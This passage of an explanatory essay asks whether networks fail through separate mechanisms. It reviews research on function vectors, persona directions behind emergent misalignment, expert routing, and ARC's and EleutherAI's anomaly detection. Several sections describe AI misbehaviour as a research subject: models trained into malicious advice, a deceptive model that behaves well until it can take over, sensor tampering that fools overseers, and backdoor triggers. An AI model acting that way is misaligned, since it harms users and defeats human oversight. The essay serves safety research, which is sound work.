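To test whether function vectors simply make certain words more likely, the researchers built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words when converted directly into word probabilities. On prompts without examples, the real antonym vector gave an accuracy of 48.2% and the substitute 4.8%. For capital cities, the real vector gave 83.2% and the substitute 58.1%, so favouring those words explains much of that vector's effect but very little of the antonym vector's. Vectors added in late layers also had much less effect, which suggests that the later layers have to compute something from them.

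Function vectors do fairly well on the test of generality. The antonym vector systematically affects how the model treats a wide range of words in several kinds of text, so it resembles a processing parameter that influences which algorithm runs. But it is general only within its task, since an antonym vector has no obvious use when the query is a country. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it works like one blended example, which seems much more like content than a processing parameter.

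The results for prompts without examples also suggest one way a network could fail under shift. GPT-J answered only 5.5% of those queries correctly, but adding a single vector raised this to 57.5%, so it already had what it needed to answer many of them. An unfamiliar prompt could cause similar errors by producing a weak vector, or one for the wrong task, while the layers that use the vector work as usual.

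### Narrow training and broad effects

A variable that affected answers on every subject would pass the test more convincingly. The best candidates come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

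Emergent misalignment comes from training, which changes the weights, so it isn't a case of an input changing how a network processes. But researchers have traced it to directions in the activations, and a prompt can also change activations along those directions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in single subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. Each became broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad advice about cars, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find out what had changed inside, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions, picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most, and tested each by steering:

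h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activation at a middle layer, v is the direction and c sets the strength. Steering leaves the weights alone.

The researchers called the direction with the greatest influence the toxic persona because it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. A persona is a character with consistent traits that the model can imitate. Steering toward this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The direction also responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. The same direction is therefore involved in both a change made by training and a change made by a prompt.

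The toxic persona can become more active before behaviour changes. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had already risen, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The change was also easy to reverse. Training the misaligned code model for 35 steps, with four examples each, lowered its score to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and 0.5% when they were correct health advice.

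The toxic persona doesn't control all bad behaviour, however. Steering toward it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering toward a direction related to sarcasm did increase factual errors. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar variety in four open-weight models, where training had strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering one feature at a time raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates.

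### A direction that exists before the training

Nadaf tested whether such directions already exist in an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. The sets of directions from four unrelated topics, including code, had an overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

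He then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad data. For a single direction v of length 1, removal means

h′ = h − (v·h)v

so that (3, 4), for example, becomes (0, 4) if v = (1, 0). The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%, although these may normally carry less of the model's activation than the persona directions do. In the opposite experiment, he added the persona directions to the original model without any training. At five increasing strengths, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

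Several of Nadaf's other results weaken the idea of a simple setting. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on, so the directions may represent the ability to play any bad character. Removing them only after training eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. When Nadaf trained models on insecure code and on the version framed as educational, the educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers, the reverse of the original finding. All of this evidence comes from one model and one researcher.

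The effect of training is also uneven. Nadaf's misaligned model gave no misaligned answers on 25 of 83 groups of questions, but nearly half of its answers on some other groups were misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven. A processing parameter can have uneven effects, just as dim light is a general condition of seeing but makes some objects much harder to recognise than others. It matters more whether the internal change is similar across prompts, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report a moderate to high overlap between the changes in activations on training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

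Harmful training data might instead damage a model's ability to keep characters apart, so that harmful traits appear in its usual character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish such damage from a simple shift toward a harmful character. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while requiring it to answer questionnaires in other characters exactly as before. If its usual character still became harmful, a shift would be enough to explain the effect. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues observed fits a shift better than damage, but a few training steps might also repair superficial damage.

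### Conversations that move the persona

Ordinary conversations can move such a variable too, without any training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several authors from Anthropic, had three language models play 275 characters, from lawyers and debuggers to ghosts and whales. For each character, the researchers averaged the activations over as many as 1,200 responses. The averages differed mainly along a few directions, between four and 19 of which accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble an AI assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as

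axis = the average activation of the default assistant − the average activation of the other characters

Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt other identities fully. The models also moved along the axis during conversations. Coding and practical questions kept them near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its position on the axis within a normal range reduced the harmful behaviour.

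This is closer to a processing parameter than a function vector is, because the topic of a conversation moves a variable that affects how the model responds to many different requests. A model tested mainly on coding and practical questions could therefore behave quite differently with distressed users, and its errors would share a cause even if they concerned unrelated subjects.

The axis describes only part of the processing, however. All the persona directions together explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the response.

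### Routing to experts

Some networks let the input choose among their weights explicitly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The layer's output is

output = Σ p(e)·E(e)

where E(e) is the output of expert e and p(e) is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for experts it doesn't pick. The network that sends X-rays and road signs to separate parts is an extreme case. If the experts were as specialised as that, many failures on unfamiliar inputs would involve a different mechanism in the plainest sense.

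Most studies find that experts' specialities are narrower and less clearly separated. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that routers are highly selective, but that experts in late layers mostly handle small operations, such as closing a bracket in a formula, rather than broad subjects. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of test favoured overlapping sets of experts. Grammatical tests favoured experts 1 and 3, and syntactic tests favoured experts 3 to 5.

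The measured amount of specialisation depends partly on how it is defined. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls an expert exclusive to a language if that language makes up more than a chosen share of its use, and shared otherwise. An expert with 70% of its use in French is exclusive if the threshold is 60% but shared if it is 80%. Individual experts may also be the wrong level at which to measure specialisation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for groups of units, spread across several experts, that relate to one subject. It measures each unit's contribution by combining its activation with its outgoing weights and the router's weight for its expert.

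Routing also depends on more than the current token. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which studies a model with very simple experts, reports that identical tokens went through 86% different experts depending on the context. Counting every difference in routing as a different process would raise the same problem as counting on/off patterns, because a layer that picks eight of 64 experts has more than four billion possible combinations. Different experts may also perform the same computation. To show that two routes are different mechanisms, researchers would have to force inputs of one kind through the experts used for the other kind and see whether performance suffers.

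*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether routers choose experts well. Training evaluates only the route the model takes, so the router gets no direct information about whether other experts would have done better. When the researchers adjusted only the router in the final layer, two models' results on competition mathematics changed. They infer that some of the models' failures come from poor choices of expert, not only from the experts' lack of ability. Unfamiliar inputs could plausibly increase such errors, since training would not have corrected the router's choices for them, but the mathematics results don't test this.

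### One fixed network processing content

All of these findings can also be interpreted as a network processing new content in its usual way. The weights never change during a run, and a persona direction may represent who is speaking, just as another direction represents what animal is in a picture. If a conversation suggests that the speaker is a villain, a network trained to continue text will produce what a villain would say. The same interpretation applies in principle to a mixture-of-experts model, because the router and all the experts are parts of one fixed function.

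Explaining these failures by shifted inputs is correct but incomplete, as a pocket calculator shows. The multiplication key is an input, like the key for 7, and pressing either one leaves the calculator's circuits the same. But the multiplication key determines what happens to the numbers, so someone explaining a wrong result would want to know which operation key had been pressed. Likewise, an activation that some layers produce as content can act as a setting for the layers that use it.

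The useful disagreement is about how later layers use the activation, which experiments can test. One could change a feature of a prompt, such as the tone of the request, and measure how much the output changes with and without the persona direction. If the direction only adds a fixed amount to certain answers, the two changes will be equal, and the direction acts as one more cue. If it makes the model more or less sensitive to tone, it changes the weight of other cues, which Lyons counts as a processing parameter. An effect confined to questions about crime would favour the content reading, while a similar effect on questions about health, cars and money would favour a general variable.

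Testing whether circuits transfer between runs with and without the persona direction could show whether the algorithm also changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that understanding how these directions produce behaviour may require circuit-level analysis.

The evidence so far favours treating persona directions as processing parameters, because the same change in activations affects answers to many unrelated questions in related ways. Function vectors are a borderline case. Routing does select which weights are used, but the studies of specialisation give little reason to think that a whole subject or kind of input has its own mechanism.

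A small test can also mislead if a few harmless-looking cues change a general variable. The network may then do well on one set of prompts and badly on another that covers the same subjects. A model that recognises a test may be responding to such a cue.

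## Detecting an unusual mechanism on a single input

Circuit comparisons need many inputs of each kind, but people who use a network often want to know about a single output. Counterfactual simulation can score one prompt, but only if researchers already know which internal variable the right answer depends on. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without that knowledge. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed it in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They suggested explaining how a network normally produces some behaviour, then checking whether the explanation still holds on each new input.

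### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with the example of a diamond in a vault and a network that accurately predicts what several cameras there will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a network to reveal information it has computed internally.) The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a security plan. But the network will predict the same images of a safe diamond for a plan that protects it and for one in which a thief takes it and feeds the cameras a false image. Both predictions are correct, so checking them against the cameras doesn't distinguish the plans.

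ARC's proposed method begins with trusted examples, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. Researchers then look for an explanation, π, of why the network predicts this appearance. π must refer to the network's weights and the properties of its inputs, so "training rewarded accurate predictions" would not qualify. If the network simulates physics, π might be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so it reflects light the same way from frame to frame.

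When a new input leads to the same prediction, we ask whether π still accounts for that prediction. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so π no longer applies.

In the general version, f is a number computed from the network's output, D is the trusted data and x\* is a new input. The task is to find how much of

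f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation in f on D, where E[f] is the average of f on D. This differs from looking for strange inputs. An unfamiliar input can be normal if the network handles it in the usual way, and a familiar-looking one can be anomalous if it doesn't.

ARC suggests testing detectors on behaviours that a language model can produce for more than one reason. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it.

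In the cat-and-dog networks, whether an input counts as anomalous depends on which behaviour we choose to explain. If ordinary cats and dogs are equally common, the average score in training is zero. In network A, the same weighted sum explains every training score and the −0.4 for the cat-shaped animal with dog's fur, so nothing is anomalous. In network B, the shape connection explains every training score but not the score for this animal, which depends on an extra unit.

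If π has to explain why the labels are right instead of why the scores vary, A is anomalous too. The labels in A are right only because texture agrees with shape in the training pictures, and that part of the explanation fails for the mixed animal. Even for a single behaviour, π may not be unique, since several circuits or algorithms can pass the same causal tests. ARC had no formal definition of an explanation when it made the proposal, and finding one was a large part of its research.

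### Can distinct mechanisms always be told apart?

The method also needs an efficient way to check whether π applies. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano considers the claim that such a check exists for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. He gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

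He knew of no function that could produce the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could distinguish. But he gave this limited weight, because the claim covers every possible computation and it's hard to search for counterexamples without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

His hardest case comes from number theory. Fermat's primality test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random a below n and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and nearly all numbers that pass are prime. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

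Both kinds of number pass because of Fermat's little theorem. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For a prime n, setting p = n gives a^(n−1) = 1, and multiplying by a gives aⁿ = a (ignoring multiples of n). For 561, we have to apply the theorem to each prime factor.

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 divided by p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
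| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a^560 is a whole-number power of a², of a^10 and of a^16. It therefore leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, so a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. (If one of these primes divides a, both remainders are zero.) So 561 divides a^561 − a and passes because of a coincidence among its factors, rather than because it has no smaller factors, as a prime does.

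ARC compares numbers that pass the Fermat primality test to plans that lead to good sensor readings. If someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, they may find a Carmichael number, which is composite but passes anyway. Similarly, a search for plans with good predicted readings may find one that tampers with the sensors.

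The Rabin–Miller test can tell the two kinds of number apart. It relies on the fact that, when we count only remainders after division by a prime, 1 has just two square roots, 1 and −1. The test starts from a^(n−1) and keeps halving the exponent as long as the result is 1. With a = 2 and remainders after division by 561,

2^560 = 1

2^280 = 1

2^140 = 67

The last number, 67, is a square root of 1 modulo 561, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560 (which is equivalent to −1), so 561 can't be prime. For any odd composite number, a random a has a reasonably high chance of showing in this way that the number is composite.

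The example isn't a counterexample because a fast test separates the two distinct reasons for passing Fermat's test. Christiano is worried because someone had to discover that fast test. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found stronger ones in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn it into Rabin–Miller. Training could similarly produce a network whose predictions depend on two mechanisms when no one has a way to find a test that distinguishes them.

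The example also shows that ARC uses "mechanism" in an unusual sense. Fermat's test follows the same procedure for 561 as for a prime. If a network ran this test, switching off its components would reveal no separate circuit for Carmichael numbers, and Lyons would say that both kinds of number go through the same algorithm. But 561 passes the test for a different reason than a prime does. ARC's explanations include properties of the input, so a mechanistic anomaly can occur without a different part of the network taking over.

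### Harmless novelty

One objection is that many harmless events are also new. Suppose the trusted examples contain no nanobots, and a robber sends a swarm of them to carry off the diamond. The AI system that guards the vault builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond drops back into place. The cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there, but it's unclear whether it stayed "for the usual reason".

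The problem is worse in ARC's example. If π is the explanation that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement because nothing disturbs them much, π fails for both the replica and the nanobot rescue, although the owner would be grateful for the rescue. Something less exotic, such as an unfamiliar drill, might also cause a false alarm if π is detailed enough.

Daniel Filan raised a similar objection when he interviewed Xu in 2023. He said a system that had learned to keep people healthy might invent a new drug, which would be new behaviour but not bad. Xu replied that new inputs don't always require new reasoning. A network that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has received before, so a detector should not react to them.

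Xu also distinguished cases where the distribution stays the same from cases where it shifts. If it stays the same, a detector with a million trusted examples can treat anything new as an anomaly and still raise a false alarm on only about one input in a million, because anything much more common would probably have appeared in the examples. This guarantee fails after a distribution shift. For example, if a model's training data contains only dates before 2024, every input in 2024 will contain a new date.

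### A deceptive model's usual reason

ARC also hoped to detect a model that behaves well in training only because this serves its hidden aims, and that turns against its users when it has a chance to succeed. ARC acknowledges that the same parts of the network may produce both kinds of behaviour, but expects their explanations to differ. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. When the model later turns against its users, its answers vary with its strategy.

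But the model may have followed one rule all along, which is to do whatever will bring it the most power in the long run. Under that rule, it acts honestly while people are watching closely and betrays them when they can't stop it. The betrayal would then come from the same mechanism as the earlier honesty, applied to a new input, as in network A. The model might also have made small subversive moves during training that no one noticed, in which case even subversion wouldn't be new.

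Filan gave the example of a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu answered that any explanation of its good behaviour has to include the check "is it before day 50?" If training covers only the first 40 days, the model behaves well throughout training because this check always returns yes. On day 50 it returns no, so part of the explanation is false and the detector should raise an alarm.

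This is a good answer for a model with such a check. But the same principle would treat the arrival of 2024 as an anomaly. Also, a model that weighs many considerations at once may have no single value that stays constant in training and then flips. A more detailed account of the "usual reason" will catch more betrayals, but it will also flag more harmless novelty. A looser account will raise fewer false alarms, but it could classify a betrayal as normal because the model "pursued its aims, as always". It isn't clear that any level of detail avoids both problems.

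### The fragility of tampering

ARC's answer to the problem of harmless novelty is that tampering fails if only part of it is carried out. Suppose a plan lets a thief take the diamond and fakes the picture on each of three cameras. If we leave the theft in place and either keep or delete each fake, there are 2³ = 8 versions of the plan. The cameras all show a diamond in one version, all show an empty vault in another, and disagree in the other six.

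If we remove part of an honest plan, such as locking the door, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still show consistent pictures. So researchers could have the network predict what the cameras would show if only part of a plan happened, and treat inconsistent pictures as a sign of tampering. This test wouldn't flag the nanobot rescue, because a weaker swarm might lose the diamond but wouldn't produce contradictory pictures.

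Nobody has worked out how to do this for a plan that people can't read. If the plan is in English, we can delete sentences, but if it is in a network's internal code, it is unclear what counts as one action. ARC hoped that explanations would provide a principled way to delete parts of a plan, but hasn't developed a concrete method. The number of versions doubles with each action, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion versions. This is a smaller problem, because a good search might find a contradictory version without trying them all.

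Tampering is harder to detect when a plan delegates it. A plan could tamper with every camera through a single action, such as hiring people or building another AI system to do it. Removing that action would change all the cameras from the false picture to the true one. One possible response from ARC is to delete steps from the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will fake the second camera". But the explanation of an honest plan also contains steps such as "gravity stays constant", and no one knows what the network would predict without them.

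The test can also wrongly flag an honest plan. If the robber attacks the cameras and the AI system defends them, deleting half the defence leaves some cameras showing false pictures and others showing accurate ones. ARC acknowledges this problem and has no solution. The proposal also doesn't help against a model that doesn't need to fool the cameras because no one can stop it once it has acted.

### Testing detectors on tampering

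Some experiments support the idea that failed tampering leaves evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for the problem. One of them turns the diamond story into short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Each program prints three measurements of the vault's contents: the greatest shine, the greatest hardness and a text description. For instance, a robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock while other code fakes the shine and the description.

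Researchers train a language model to predict the measurements from the program, then try to turn it into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones. All three measurements are positive in both cases, but the diamond is present in a real positive and gone in a fake one. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The data don't include labels showing which untrusted programs are real positives and which are fake.

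This design directly tests how a detector handles harmless novelty. The trusted programs use 29 templates for the characters' actions, and the untrusted ones use a further 76. Many real positives therefore contain unfamiliar actions, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar program would do badly.

One technique trains a probe on programs whose measurements disagree, in the hope that it will also recognise successful tampering. Another trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, without any information about tampering, and relies on fake positives looking less like the trusted ones than real positives do. Both techniques, along with two others, beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper is inconsistent about how well they did. Its results section describes them as well short of a detector trained on the right answers, while its discussion describes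 them as almost matching it.

The other datasets were harder. On a dataset of stories about an AI system that either earns a profit or deceives its auditors, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on a dataset of edited texts. On a dataset of programs that may pass their tests without being correct, no technique clearly beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues note that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the edited-text and program datasets, but they can't say whether this is why their techniques struggled.

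The success on the diamond programs shows that the model's activations contain information about whether the diamond is really there, but not that the model used a different mechanism. The model's task was always to predict measurements, and the tampering took place in the program it was reading. Lyons would probably count the difference between "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" as a difference in content.

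### Alice and Bob

The *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes models meant to answer questions in two different ways. The group fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on 12 sets of questions. The model learned to answer accurately when a prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it named Bob. The unreliable rule sometimes gave the right answer. The detector had access only to Alice's prompts in advance and had to recognise Bob's.

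An earlier detector had separated the two characters' prompts with an average AUC-ROC of 0.95, but it could have done so from the names alone. The researchers therefore gave each character many names and held some out for the test. They also took the trusted prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test prompts from the hardest quarter, so that some normal inputs would be unfamiliar too. They dropped two sets of questions on which the model hadn't learned Bob's behaviour well enough.

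The most successful detector for single inputs used the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far an activation lies from the average trusted activation, relative to how much trusted activations vary in that direction. Suppose trusted activations have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An activation 3 units from the average then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction, or 6 if it lies in the second.

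The researchers also tried features closer to a mechanism. They estimated how much ablating each attention head would change the model's choice between "yes" and "no". The table shows the best average AUC-ROC for each type of feature.

| Features | Scoring one input at a time | Using the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Estimated effects of ablation | 0.853 | 0.864 |

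The averages don't show how much scores varied between sets of questions. The Mahalanobis detector scored at least 0.988 on most sets, but consistently separating the characters was difficult with every method on questions about science and sentiment. Estimated effects did better than activations on one set, about whether one sentence follows from another. However, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that no mechanistic method consistently beat the detectors that used only activations.

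The Mahalanobis detector recognised Bob about equally well when both characters' methods gave the same answer (0.866) and when they gave different ones (0.856), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. But it may have been detecting a record of who was speaking rather than the method that produced the answer.

Later results make this more likely. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, the same detectors worked about as well on Llama 3.1 8B for arithmetic but poorly for every other kind of question. The researchers measured how far apart the two characters' activations were:

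S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / total variance

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each character's prompts. S predicted the Mahalanobis detector's success very well, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. So the detector worked when Bob's activations were far from Alice's, and otherwise it mostly failed, even if the model followed a different rule for Bob.

EleutherAI takes this as evidence that a model can develop important unusual behaviour that these methods miss. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, by the researchers' own measure, at least one of Llama's characters didn't behave as intended on three sets of questions. Two more elaborate ways of describing activations, including a sparse autoencoder, did no better than the Mahalanobis distance, and EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a later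 paper from the project, also reports strong results on some tasks but inconsistent results overall.

### Inputs that depend on the same weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that uses a network's losses instead of its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on an input, treating the network's original answer as correct. If the network's answers to two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. An input whose losses correlate poorly with those of trusted inputs gets a high anomaly score.

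The researchers tested the method mainly on backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes a network give an answer that an attacker chose. Across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, its average effectiveness was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

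One language model responded with a fixed hostile sentence when a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUC-ROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761. But the fixed sentence is very different from an ordinary helpful answer, so some of this success may come from the unusual output rather than from an unusual mechanism.

The Alice and Bob arithmetic task avoids that problem because both characters answer "true" or "false". A version of the method that compares all the test inputs with each other separated the characters perfectly. However, Keenan and colleagues did not make the test questions harder than the trusted ones, and they used only the names Alice and Bob. As in EleutherAI's early work, the method could have told the characters apart by their names.

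A test with contaminated trusted images gives better evidence that the method detects something specific. The basic detector had an AUC-ROC of 0.984 on one backdoor. This fell to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, but only to 0.983 when 5% contained a different trigger. Adding noise to all the trusted images also made almost no difference. A detector that only measured how unusual an image was would probably have been more sensitive to the different trigger and the noise.

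But the method also flags unfamiliar inputs when there is no backdoor. On a standard test for out-of-distribution images, it performed about as well as existing detectors. Keenan and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is general, but it also means that a high score does not by itself show that a separate mechanism caused an error.

Network A shows why. Call its weights on shape and texture w1 and w2. For both kinds of training picture, the network's support for its answer is w1 + w2. For the cat-shaped animal with dog's fur, its support for "dog" is w2 − w1. If the two weights change independently and by similar amounts, then

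Cov(w1 + w2, w2 − w1) = Var(w2) − Var(w1) = 0

where Var is a weight's variance and Cov, the covariance, is zero when two quantities are uncorrelated. For small changes, the animal's losses therefore don't correlate with those of any trusted picture, and the method marks it as anomalous, although A has no separate mechanism. In network B, a larger weight on shape strengthens the trusted answers but weakens the answer "dog" for the mixed animal. The correlation is negative, and the method again reports an anomaly.

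A much cruder detector, *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, 2026), does better on this pair. It learns the range of values each unit takes on normal data and looks for values outside it. The table compares the three approaches.

| Detector | Mixed animal in network A | Mixed animal in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the training range | Normal | Anomalous |
| Mahalanobis distance | Anomalous | Anomalous |
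| Correlation of losses | Anomalous | Anomalous |

A range check would detect B but not A, because the extra unit in B was always zero in training and now has a value of 1, while the shape term, the texture term and the total in A all stay within their usual ranges. The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to A because it accounts for combinations of values, and shape and texture never disagreed in training. Range checks would be less reliable in general, because an unusually bright picture could push a unit out of its range without any new mechanism, and a new mechanism could consist of ordinary values in an unusual combination.

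A convincing test would need both unfamiliar inputs that a network is known to process in its usual way, such as Xu's larger numbers, and familiar-looking inputs that it processes differently. The closest so far is EleutherAI's set of hard questions for Alice, where the detectors succeeded on some subjects and failed on others. Experiments have shown that detectors can often pick out inputs that a network represents or handles unusually. They have not yet shown that detectors can distinguish a separate mechanism from the usual one working on unfamiliar inputs.

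### ARC's change of direction

ARC has since moved to the more concrete goal of estimating how a network behaves on average from its internal structure, at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knew the events were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million inputs in total.

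Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the programme. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC writes that it is "mostly on the back burner" while the group works on why models perform well in training. He can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He adds that nobody has yet stated the hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, so the claim to which Christiano gave a 20% chance can't yet be proved or refuted.

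## When a failure calls for its own evaluation

Detectors can't yet determine whether a separate mechanism produced a single wrong answer. Developers still have to decide which kinds of input to test separately, and an overall accuracy score gives them little help.

### What a pooled score hides

Suppose a network gets 99% of familiar inputs right but only 19% of unfamiliar ones, and the unfamiliar inputs make up 5% of the test. Its overall accuracy is

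0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.9405 + 0.0095 = 0.95

In a test of 10,000 inputs, one network makes 95 errors on the 9,500 familiar inputs and 405 on the 500 unfamiliar ones, so 5% of the inputs account for 81% of the errors. Its overall accuracy is 95%, the same as that of a second network that is 95% accurate on both kinds of input. If half of later inputs are unfamiliar, the first network's accuracy falls to 59%, while the second's stays at 95%.

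A good test score does come with a statistical guarantee, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain. The test inputs must be a random sample from the distribution that the network will face, and nobody may have used them to train or choose the network. One standard version, Hoeffding's inequality, is

P(measured accuracy misses true accuracy by d or more) ≤ 2·e^(−2Nd²)

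where N is the number of test inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of an error of five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. But this applies to the average over the whole mixture. About 50 of those inputs are unfamiliar, and for them the formula gives 1.56, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Fifty inputs are still enough to expose a very large gap, since the chance of missing by 20 points or more is at most 3.7%. If the distribution changes after the test, the guarantee no longer applies at all.

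### Why either diagnosis can require a test

A separate mechanism needs its own test because success on other inputs may provide no information about it. In network B, the cat-shaped animal with dog's fur gets a score of 1 − c, where c is the weight on the extra unit. With c = 1.4 the network wrongly answers "dog", and with c = 0.5 it would correctly answer "cat". The extra units are inactive on the training pictures, so a tester could not determine c from any number of those pictures.

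A shared mechanism can fail just as badly, because the same computation can be perfectly reliable over one range of inputs and always wrong over another. If network A's weights on shape and texture are w1 and w2, an ordinary cat gets a score of w1 + w2 and the mixed animal gets w1 − w2. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give scores of 1.0 and −0.4, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 1.0 and 0.2. Testing on familiar pictures therefore measures only the sum of the weights, but the answer for the mixed animal depends on their difference.

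A large measured gap in accuracy therefore justifies a separate evaluation, whatever the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism matters more when labelled examples of the new kind are scarce, or when a developer must decide which other inputs to test. If a driving system uses one computation in all weather and is 96% accurate in light fog and 80% accurate in thick fog, about 88% is a reasonable guess for medium fog. If a different mechanism takes over at some density, accuracy may change abruptly there, so the developer needs results from both sides of that point. This is only a rule of thumb, because a shared computation can also cross a threshold, as A does when w1 exceeds w2.

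For language models, the tools and checkers attached to the network also matter. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, counts them as part of the system when asking whether evidence about it supports expectations about nearby tasks. A model that runs its own code can read an error message and fix the mistake, but the same model can't do this without the tool. Good results with the tool are therefore poor evidence about the model alone, even though the weights are identical.

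### The range over which to measure reliability

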